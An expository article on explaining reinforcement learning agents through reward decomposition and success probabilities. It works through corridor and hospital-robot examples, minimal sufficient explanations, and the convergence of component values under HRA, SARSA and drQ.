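# Reward decomposition and success-probability explanations for reinforcement learning agents

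## What needs explaining when a reinforcement learning agent acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games and control robots. Many of these agents use deep neural networks, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action by reading its network's parameters. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices in a form people can use.

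Two families of methods explain an agent's actions by predicting what will follow them. Reward decomposition splits the agent's predicted total reward into named parts, such as a fuel penalty and a landing bonus, so that a person can compare actions part by part. Success-probability explanations give the chance that the agent will complete its task after each action. Both provide information missing from the single number that many agents use to rank their actions.

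### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot moves left or right in a corridor of three cells, with a stairwell to the left of cell 1 and the delivery desk to the right of cell 3. Reaching the desk earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The run ends when the robot reaches the desk or rolls into the stairwell. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a grid of this shape.

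The robot's position is the *state*, and left and right are its *actions*. A *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Since most moves earn nothing at once, the robot has to weigh later rewards too, and it does so through the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes the agent prefer short routes.

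The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Moving right is worth 1 from cell 3, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from cell 2, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from cell 1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value follows the *greedy* policy.

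| Cell and move | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1, right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 2, left | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cell 2, right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cell 3, left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor, $\gamma$, strongly affects how the robot's actions score. At 0, the robot ignores everything beyond its next move. At 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward, so both directions in cell 2 score the same because either can still end at the desk. The designer picks $\gamma$, so some of the robot's apparent preferences come from the designer.

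### How the agent learns its values

The table above assumes a known map. A learning agent usually has none, and must estimate Q-values from experience. *Q-learning* does this with one update after every move:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\text{target} - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

The target is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracketed term is the difference between that target and the old estimate, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. Murphy traces the process with $\eta = 1$ and all values starting at 0. The first run to reach the desk sets "right from cell 3" to 1 and changes no other value. The values then update backwards along the corridor, with "right from cell 2" rising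 to 0.9 on the second run and "right from cell 1" rising to 0.81 on the third.

None of this happens unless the robot sometimes tries moves that look bad. The usual method is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the robot acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. This raises the question of whether the Q-values should describe the robot's behavior with exploration or without it.

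Q-learning gives the greedy answer, because its update uses the best next action whether or not the robot goes on to take it. This makes it an *off-policy* method: it learns about one policy while following another. *SARSA* is *on-policy*. It replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the next action $a'$ that the agent actually picks, exploration included:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

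Suppose the robot chooses one move in five at random. Half of those random moves are to the right, so it goes the wrong way one move in ten. Under that policy, the value of moving right from cell 1 is about 0.77, compared with the 0.81 that Q-learning learns. If exploration fades to zero while the robot still visits every state and action often enough, SARSA also converges to the optimal values.

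The gap can be large enough to change the agent's route. In one example, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge, receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and explores on a tenth of its moves. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and the agent sometimes falls because it is still exploring. SARSA settles on a longer path away from the edge. A user therefore can't make much sense of a Q-value without knowing which policy it assumes the agent will follow.

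A table of values works for three cells. It does not work for camera images, where the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice. The *deep Q-network* (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values instead. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the Q-learning target. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as

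$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\theta^-$ for those of a separate target network, which helps to keep training stable. The expectation runs over a store of past moves, the *replay buffer*. DQN agents beat human players at various Atari games, but the values they learn are estimates, and sometimes poor ones. Learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation, updates toward the agent's own estimates and off-policy data. Murphy reproduces a seven-state example in which every true value is zero and the learned parameters still run off to infinity.

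Finding the action with the highest value is easy when there are only two actions, but hard when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. *Actor-critic* methods avoid this problem by learning a policy (the *actor*) directly, along with a value estimate (the *critic*) that guides the actor's training. The trained actor can pick actions without using the critic, so the critic's values do not necessarily determine its choice, whereas a greedy DQN agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

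### Why a Q-value explains so little

In the corridor, the 0.81 for moving right from cell 1 represents a guaranteed delivery on the third move. But an 81% chance of delivering on the next move would also score 0.81, as would a guaranteed delivery on the next move with a 0.19 penalty for battery use. A person who sees only the number can't tell whether the plan is slow, risky, or uses a lot of battery, and they probably care about those differences.

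The Q-value's unit doesn't help explain the action either. A designer chose the rewards, and if all of them were multiplied by 100, the Q-value would become 81 and the robot would behave exactly as before. The greedy robot always reaches the desk, so 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance of success here. The value is below 1 only because of discounting.

Q-values rank actions, which seems to answer the question people tend to ask. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that explanations are *contrastive*. People usually want to know why an event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the *foil*. For example, someone who asks why a robot went right usually wants to know why it went right instead of left.

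We can always explain a Q-learning agent's choice by citing its Q-values. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, right scored 0.9 and left scored 0.73. This explanation is true but nearly useless, because it only restates the choice in numbers. It is more informative to say that the agent can reach the desk from either direction, but going left wastes two moves. Anyone can work that out by looking at the corridor. The case for breaking the Q-value into parts is strongest in tasks with fuel, collisions, deadlines and bonuses, where nobody can see the reasons for a choice just by looking.

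Miller also finds that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes from many, which favours short lists of reasons over complete ones, and that citing probabilities tends to work less well than citing causes. The second finding applies only partly to success-probability explanations. It concerns statistical generalisations used to explain why an event occurred, whereas a success-probability explanation compares the prospects of two options, which is closer to a reason for choosing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, in which one action has an 85% probability of task success and the alternative has 38%. A user given these figures may well still ask what makes the other action so bad, which the percentages don't explain.

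### One choice or the whole policy

The discussion so far concerns a single decision. Milani and colleagues use the common terms *local* for an explanation of one output and *global* for an explanation of the model as a whole. Someone who has just watched the robot turn round in a hallway needs a local explanation. A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot needs a global one, because collecting many local explanations would be a poor way to learn how it behaves in general.

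Q-values can serve global explanation as well. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, summarises an agent by showing clips of it in important states, and scores importance as the gap between the best and worst Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

With the corridor's values at $\gamma = 0.9$, cell 1 scores 0.81, while cells 2 and 3 score 0.17 and 0.19. The summary would therefore show the robot in cell 1, beside the stairwell, the only place where a wrong move ends the run. That clip is a sensible choice, but the viewer still has to work out why the robot moved away.

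### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can satisfy its audience while misdescribing the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

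An explanation of a reinforcement learning agent's choice is faithful if it reflects what determined that choice. Milani and colleagues worry about systems that learn from people's explanations of actions and then produce similar ones for the agent. These explanations may sound right and increase trust in the agent, but that trust has no basis unless they are connected to how the agent decides. This connection is hard to check. According to a thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxy tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

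### Other ways to explain an agent

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the explanation methods by what they explain. He counts 176 works that explain the policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of moves. The works on whole policies include summaries like HIGHLIGHTS, but more often they present the policy in a readable form, such as a decision tree.

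Saulières divides explanations of single actions into those that point to features of the current state and those that describe expected outcomes. *Saliency maps* are the most common feature-based method, with 32 works. They shade the parts of an image that mattered most to the choice. Some methods find these parts by blurring one patch at a time and measuring how the agent's output changes. Saliency maps require the state to be an image, and Milani and colleagues regard the conclusions people draw from them as highly subjective. A saliency map of the corridor might highlight the stairwell, and the viewer would have to guess whether the robot was avoiding it or heading for it.

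Explanations by expected outcome instead describe what an action is likely to lead to. Five works use *causal models*, diagrams of which actions affect which features of the world, so that a user can trace an action to its consequences. Four give the probability of reaching a certain state or type of state, and this group includes success-probability explanations. Ten explain an action by its expected reward, and eight of those use reward decomposition.

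These groupings are not settled. Milani and colleagues place reward decomposition and success probabilities under explanations of the learning process and the task, while Qing and colleagues sort the field by whether a method explains the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. The limited evidence is a more serious problem, since only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning tested their method in a user study.

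## How does splitting the reward explain a choice?

Most reward functions are sums of several terms. The reward for a delivery robot, for example, will probably combine a bonus for each delivery with penalties for battery use and collisions, and the agent will receive only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate during learning, so the agent learns one predicted value for each term.

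*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing agent that swerves. Separate values for progress and for crashing can show whether it swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid a crash, which its overall Q-values can't. The paper also mentions the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

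### Splitting the Q-value

Let $C$ be the set of reward components. Each move now yields a vector of rewards, with one entry $R_c(s,a)$ for each component $c$, and the entries add up to the old reward:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

The agent still tries to maximise the total. But each component now has a *component value*, which is a Q-value that counts only that one kind of reward:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

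The component values add up to the ordinary Q-value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write out the proof. It replaces the reward with the sum of its components, swaps the order of the two sums, and then uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on one another:

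$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{c} R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The identity is exact, and it holds however complicated a function of the state each component is, as long as the components sum to the total reward.

Three plans for the delivery robot had the same Q-value of 0.81. Splitting the value into a delivery part and a battery part gives:

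| Plan | Delivery | Battery | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delivery on the third move | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 81% chance of delivery on the next move | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Certain delivery on the next move, with a battery penalty | 1 | −0.19 | 0.81 |

Splitting the reward by type shows which plan drains the battery, but it can't distinguish the slow plan from the risky one, because delay and uncertainty both reduce the same delivery reward.

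MacGlashan and colleagues also let each component carry a weight $w_c$, which gives $Q^{\pi} = \sum_c w_c Q_c^{\pi}$. The weights stay outside the component values, so a designer can double the collision penalty and recompute the current policy's Q-values without further training. The new Q-values apply only to that policy. A robot retrained under the doubled penalty might well take other routes, and the designer can't use the old component values to predict its return on them.

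### One policy for every part

The proof requires the same policy $\pi$ in every term. Each component value must describe what the agent will earn under the policy it actually follows, which is the one chosen for the total reward. Maximizing each component separately and then adding the results generally gives the wrong total, because different components may be maximized by different policies.

Suppose that a charging dock replaces the stairwell at the left end of the robot's corridor. Reaching the dock earns 1 unit of "charging" reward, reaching the desk earns 1 unit of "delivery" reward, and either one ends the run. In cell 3, next to the desk, moving right earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. Now suppose that each component's value for moving left is calculated as if the robot will then maximise that component alone. The delivery value is 0.9² = 0.81, because the robot would turn round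 and reach the desk two moves later. The charging value is also 0.81, because the robot would carry on and reach the dock two moves later. The sum is 1.62, so moving left appears better than moving right, although no run can earn both rewards and the true value of moving left is at most 0.81.

The same error makes right look better than left in cell 1. A robot that chose its actions using these sums would walk back and forth along the corridor and never reach a destination.

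Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified the problem in a design where several subagents, each with its own reward, report Q-values to a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum. The design reaches a globally optimal policy when every subagent learns with SARSA, which uses the action the whole agent actually takes next, but the result is suboptimal when every subagent runs Q-learning on its own reward. This flaw arguably harms explanation more than behavior, since a bar chart of the Q-learning values would show the user rewards from futures that cannot all happen.

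### Comparing two actions

People usually ask why an agent did one thing instead of another, as Miller's survey found, so the natural object to show them is a difference. The *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts the component values of one action from those of the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_2) \quad \text{for each } c \in C$$

A positive entry is a reason to prefer $a_1$, and a negative entry is a reason to prefer $a_2$. The entries sum to the difference between the two Q-values, by the additive identity, so the list accounts for the agent's entire preference.

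Suppose that a hospital's delivery robot takes a short cut through the lobby when it could have used the service corridor. Its designer gave it five reward components, and the component values for the two routes are:

| Component | Lobby | Service corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Battery use | −4 | −7 | +3 |
| Wheel wear | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Blocking people's way | −6 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
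| Collisions | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **0.3** | **−2.7** | **+3** |

The lobby scores 3 points higher. The robot predicts that it will arrive sooner and use less power, but also that it will get in people's way.

The differences matter more here than the values they come from. If both routes also carried a 20-point bonus for finishing the shift, that bonus would be by far the largest value in the first two columns but would not affect the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues give a three-component example in which one component has a large value but little effect on the decision, because its value barely changes from action to action.

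An RDX is usually a bar chart. Saulières reproduces one by Iucci and colleagues from a task where a robot works alongside a person. It compares two robot speeds across four types of reward, and a reader can take in four bars at a glance. With ten or twenty bars, some positive and some negative, most readers would want to know which ones matter.

### The shortest list that settles it

Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list with a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which consists of a small set of reasons for the choice and a small set of reasons against it. They first add up the size of everything that counts against the preferred action, which they call its disadvantage $d$:

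$$d = \sum_{c\,:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The critical reasons for the choice are the smallest set of components whose differences together outweigh $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

A greedy procedure finds a smallest set without searching through every possible set. It sorts the positive differences from largest to smallest and adds them one at a time until the total passes $d$. This works because no other choice of $k$ reasons can have a larger sum than the $k$ largest. If several sets of the same size pass the test, the explanation uses the one with the largest sum.

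For the hospital robot, $d$ = 5.5 + 0.5 = 6. Punctuality contributes +5, which is less than 6. Adding battery use brings the total to 8, which is more than 6, so the procedure stops. Punctuality and wheel wear would total exactly 6, but a tie doesn't count. The critical reasons for the lobby are therefore punctuality and battery use.

A user might now ask why the list mentions the battery at all, when punctuality is so much the bigger gain. The reasons against the choice answer this. Juozapaitis and colleagues take the critical reasons for the choice, remove the smallest, and call what remains the *just-insufficient advantage* $v$:

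$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

The critical reasons against are the smallest set of disadvantages that together exceed $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

Here $v$ = 8 − 3 = 5. Blocking people's way counts 5.5 against the lobby, which is more than 5, so that reason alone is enough. The finished explanation, with three entries instead of the RDX's five, is that the robot chose the lobby for punctuality and battery use, despite blocking people's way. Without the battery saving, the gain in punctuality would not have made up for that drawback.

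The explanation leaves out collisions because their difference is only −0.5, and the MSX selects reasons by size alone, measured in the designer's reward units. A hospital might consider the higher risk of collision the most important fact about the short cut. A short list suits people's preference for one or two causes, but a user who sees only that list has to trust that the designer's units match their own concerns.

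How much the MSX shortens the list depends on the case, and sometimes it doesn't shorten it at all. If the differences were +3, +2, +1 and −5.5, the two largest gains would sum to only 5, so the MSX would need all three to outweigh the disadvantage of 5.5. Removing the smallest gain gives $v$ = 5, which the disadvantage exceeds, so the MSX would include the disadvantage too and contain all four entries of the RDX.

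At the other extreme, every difference is positive, as with +5, +3 and +1. There is no disadvantage to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues say both sets are then empty, which signals that the agent predicts $a_1$ will do better in every respect. Taken literally, their formula doesn't give this result. The empty set sums to 0, which is not greater than a disadvantage of 0, so the strict inequality requires one reason. The empty explanation is best treated as a separate convention, and an interface should probably display it as "better on every count" rather than as a blank chart.

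### From planners to learning agents

Minimal sufficient explanations began in automated planning. A planner of this kind computes the best policy from a complete model of the task instead of learning by trial and error. The model, called a *Markov decision process*, lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) wanted to explain the advice of such planners to the people who received it. One of their planners recommended pairs of elective courses to students at the University of Waterloo, using probabilities drawn from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Another prompted people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, and its explanations were for the caregivers.

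Their explanations use the *occupancy frequency* $\lambda$, the expected discounted number of times a policy reaches a given situation. Multiplying this frequency by the reward in that situation gives one term of the policy's value, and the sum of these terms is the full value. The program inserts the chosen terms into template sentences. In one example, it recommended two named courses because they were likely to lead to six completed courses by the final academic term, with a frequency of about 0.86, and no other action had a higher frequency.

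To keep the explanation short, the program looks for the fewest terms that prove the recommended action best. It counts each included term at its real value and assumes the worst about each term that it leaves out. A shorter restatement by Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, gives the value of an explanation $E$ as

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i\, r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j\, r_{\min}$$

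where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The explanation is sufficient if $V_E$ is higher than the Q-value of every other action. The program sorts the terms by how much each would add to $V_E$ and includes them from the top until it clears that bar.

The explanations were short. For handwashing there were 19 possible terms, and none of 382 randomly generated starting states required more than six. In course advising, 134 states required one term and 48 required two. Explanations needed more terms when the best two actions were closer in value. The second-best action averaged 46% of the best action's value in states that needed one term and 81% in states that needed two.

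Khan and colleagues also showed their explanations to 37 students, who rated three each. In 59% of cases, the students said they understood the explanation without further information. They initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those cases. Many wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind. The original definition doesn't address that question, since it compares the best action with all the others at once. The researchers then filled in the same sentences for the student's preferred courses so that these could be compared with the recommended ones.

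Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), based the method on comparing two actions and applied it to learning agents. They worked with *adaptive programs*, in which a programmer leaves some decisions for reinforcement learning to fill in. The programmer tags each reward in the code with a type, and the program learns separate Q-values for each type. This paper introduced the RDX, along with an MSX that listed only reasons in favor of the choice.

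Erwig and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit while lightning strikes at random, and a strike ends the game. They used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit positions and one for lightning. In one state the agent preferred moving right to moving up. The disadvantages of moving right totaled 0.20 and the gains from three fruits totaled 0.22, so the MSX consisted of those three fruits. When the alternative was moving left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough to explain the preference in the vast majority of cases. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small synthetic game. The margins are also thin, so a modest error in the learned values could change which fruits appear in the explanation.

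Juozapaitis and colleagues added the reasons against a choice, and a learning method with a proof that the component values converge to the correct values. They also built an interface, intended first for reinforcement learning experts, in which a user steps through a recorded run, picks two actions and views the RDX and MSX for that moment. Using it, they noticed, for instance, that a simulated moon lander was acting mostly on *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that speed up learning but are not part of the real goal.

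The 2009 and 2019 definitions share a name and a greedy procedure, but they can give very different explanations. Suppose the best action has two terms worth 6 and 4, its only rival has 5 and 2 for the same terms, and the lowest possible reward is 0. Under the 2009 definition, the explanation must include both terms, because the 6 alone does not beat the rival's total of 7. Under the 2019 definition, the differences are +1 and +2, so the action has no disadvantages to outweigh and the explanation is empty. The older definition gives omitted terms their lowest possible value, while the newer one uses the agent's actual predictions for the disadvantages. The newer definition seems better suited to explaining an agent, because the agent's preference depends on those predictions and not on a worst case. The older one gives a stronger guarantee, since the terms it lists prove that the action beats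 every alternative.

Both later papers say that Khan and colleagues did not use reward decomposition, and Erwig and colleagues add that the 2009 method in effect treats each state as its own component, which would limit it to small problems. That description fits only the first version of the 2009 definition. The second version splits the reward into variables, such as one for each degree requirement, and uses one term for each value a variable can take. This let the program explain course choices in about a second in a task with 117.4 million states. The later papers added learning the parts without a model of the task and subtracting them between two actions.

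### What the parts leave out

A component value is a sum over time, so it hides when the rewards will arrive. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, write the Q-value as a double sum over components and time steps:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t,k} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Reward decomposition keeps the $K$ reward components separate and sums each one over the time steps. Splitting by time keeps the steps separate, so it can show that a plan's reward lies far in the future. One system offers both splits and uses language models to answer an operator's questions about an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return the separate components, and a simulator predicts the likely course of events.

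The parts also don't show which events produced them. The hospital robot's −5.5 for blocking people's way could come from one long wait at the lifts or from a dozen brief encounters. This hardly mattered in the fruit game, since each fruit had its own reward type, but few designers will define a component for every event. Saulières describes a variant by Tsuchiya and colleagues that comes closer to identifying events. The user lists types of state in advance, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type.

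An RDX also doesn't show what the agent was responding to. The robot may expect to block people because its camera shows a crowd, or because it has learned that the lobby is busy at noon, and the bar would be the same length in both cases. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of reward decomposition. In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the agent scores both by hitting the gopher and by filling holes, and separate values for the two don't show which parts of the screen each value depends on. To address this, they train a filter for each component that passes on only the parts of the state relevant to that reward. Kim and colleagues leave the component values as they are and use a separate tool, DeepSHAP, to estimate how much each input contributed to the agent's action.

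## Are the learned parts correct?

The true component values always add up to the Q-value, but an agent has only estimates of them, and it can behave well even when those estimates are wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's estimate of its delivery value is 5 too high and its estimate of its collision value is 5 too low. The errors cancel in the total, so the robot can still act correctly while two bars in its explanation are wrong.

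Whether the estimates can be right at all depends on one detail of the learning rule.

### The choice of next action

When a move takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, it adjusts each component value toward a target:

$$\text{target}_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

Three methods use this target and differ only in $a'$, the next action they assume.

| Method | Next action $a'$ |
|---|---|
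| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for component $c$ alone, $\arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$ |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent actually takes next, exploration included |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The best action for the sum, $\arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s',a)$ |

None of these updates began as a way to explain agents. Russell and Zimdars used decomposed SARSA to build one agent out of several simpler ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues took drQ's update from Kok and Vlassis's 2004 method for cooperating agents, and treated each reward component as one of those agents.

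Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to help agents learn faster. The value of a whole game can be too complicated for a network to learn well, but the value of a single fruit depends on little more than the agent's position and whether the fruit is still there. HRA therefore gives each component its own output, or *head*, usually on a shared network. The researchers acknowledge that the heads' optimal values generally don't add up to the optimal values for the whole task. They accepted a good policy instead of the best one because it was easier to learn.

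### Waiting between two prizes

An agent stands between two prizes worth 1 each. It can take the left prize, take the right prize or wait, and taking either one ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking a prize is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.9 because it delays the prize by a step.

HRA gets a different answer because of the same error that kept the corridor robot walking back and forth between the desk and the charging dock. Each prize's component gives waiting a value of 0.9, as if the agent will take that prize next. These values add up to 1.8, more than the 1 for taking a prize now, so the agent waits at every step and earns nothing.

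The table shows what each method learns about waiting if the agent breaks ties in favor of the left prize. The SARSA results also assume that the agent chooses at random among the three actions on one move in ten.

| Method | Left prize | Right prize | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| drQ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

More training won't help HRA, because 1.8 is the value its update converges to. The cause is a general inequality:

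$$\sum_c \max_a Q_c(s',a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_c Q_c(s',a)$$

HRA uses the left side, but an agent that takes one action at a time can only get the right side. The two sides are equal when one action is best for every component, and the error grows as the components disagree more about which action is best.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies this error and calls a state that traps the agent an *attractor*. For prizes worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting scores $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, and the agent waits forever if this is more than the larger prize. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes a prize only if it is worth more than nine times the other. The trap can therefore occur even when the prizes are unequal, and the paper notes that making the agent act more randomly wouldn't fix it.

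The problem can also arise when the run continues after the first prize. In another of the paper's examples, three fruits lie two moves away to the north, east and west, and a wall is to the south. Moving toward one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, HRA scores that step at 2.36 and walking into the wall at 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

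The same thing happened in a larger game. Laroche and colleagues trained agents to collect fruit in a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. With HRA's update and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but a fruit collected on the fifth move counts for less than 3% of its reward, so the agent barely takes distant fruit into account. Its scores also became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

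HRA is best known for scoring 25,304 points in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from the game's usual start, compared with 6,673 for the best earlier program and 15,693 for a human player. That score provides little evidence about the values described above, because van Seijen and colleagues used a different next action for this game, training each part to predict what a player moving at random would earn. Since every part uses the same policy, the sums are consistent again, but they describe a random player, not the agent. Laroche and colleagues found that such values make an agent too cautious near danger. For example, it would avoid crossing a bridge because a player moving at random would probably fall off.

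### What drQ guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ learns the correct parts. For every component, state and action, with probability 1,

$$Q_c^{\,t}(s,a) \;\to\; Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $t$ counts the updates, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the total reward. The theorem applies to an agent that keeps a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The agent must update every entry infinitely often, and its learning rates $\eta_t$ must satisfy

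$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

In other words, the learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough for the agent to correct its early mistakes. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions, while a fixed rate fails the second because it never shrinks. Ordinary Q-learning needs the same conditions.

The total value is the easy part. Write $a^+$ for the action that is best for the sum. Adding up drQ's targets gives

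$$\sum_c \left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right] = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a)$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning target, so the existing proofs already show that the total converges.

Those proofs don't extend to the parts, because they rely on a property called *contraction*. If two sets of estimates differ by at most some amount, the targets computed from them differ by at most $\gamma$ times that amount, so errors shrink as the agent keeps updating. drQ's component targets can violate this property. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot's next state offers a delivery desk and a charging dock, with estimates of 1.00 in delivery reward for the desk and 0.99 in charging reward for the dock. The desk is best, so the delivery target is 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.9. Raising the dock's estimate by just 0.02 makes the dock best, and because the dock earns no delivery reward, the delivery target falls by 0.9 to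 0.

Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that a contraction exists after a finite number of updates. The total value converges regardless of the component values, and once it is accurate enough, the greedy policy stops changing. After that, learning each component only requires evaluating a fixed policy, a standard problem whose solution is the correct component value.

Ties between actions make it harder to say whether the learned parts are correct. In the two-prize example, taking the left prize and taking the right prize are equally good, so there are two best policies. Waiting is worth 0.9 in left-prize reward under one and 0.9 in right-prize reward under the other. Small estimation errors could keep switching the greedy action between the two prizes. The total for waiting would still settle at 0.9, but its split between the prizes would depend on how the agent breaks ties. An explanation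 that names one prize as the reason for waiting would then be partly arbitrary.

Laroche and colleagues had already analyzed an update that assumes the same next action as drQ. They showed that if every component has access to the full state, only the optimal total is consistent with this update. This condition conflicts with HRA's main advantage, which is that each head can be trained without most of the game state. A component with information about only one fruit doesn't have enough information to determine which action is best for all of them.

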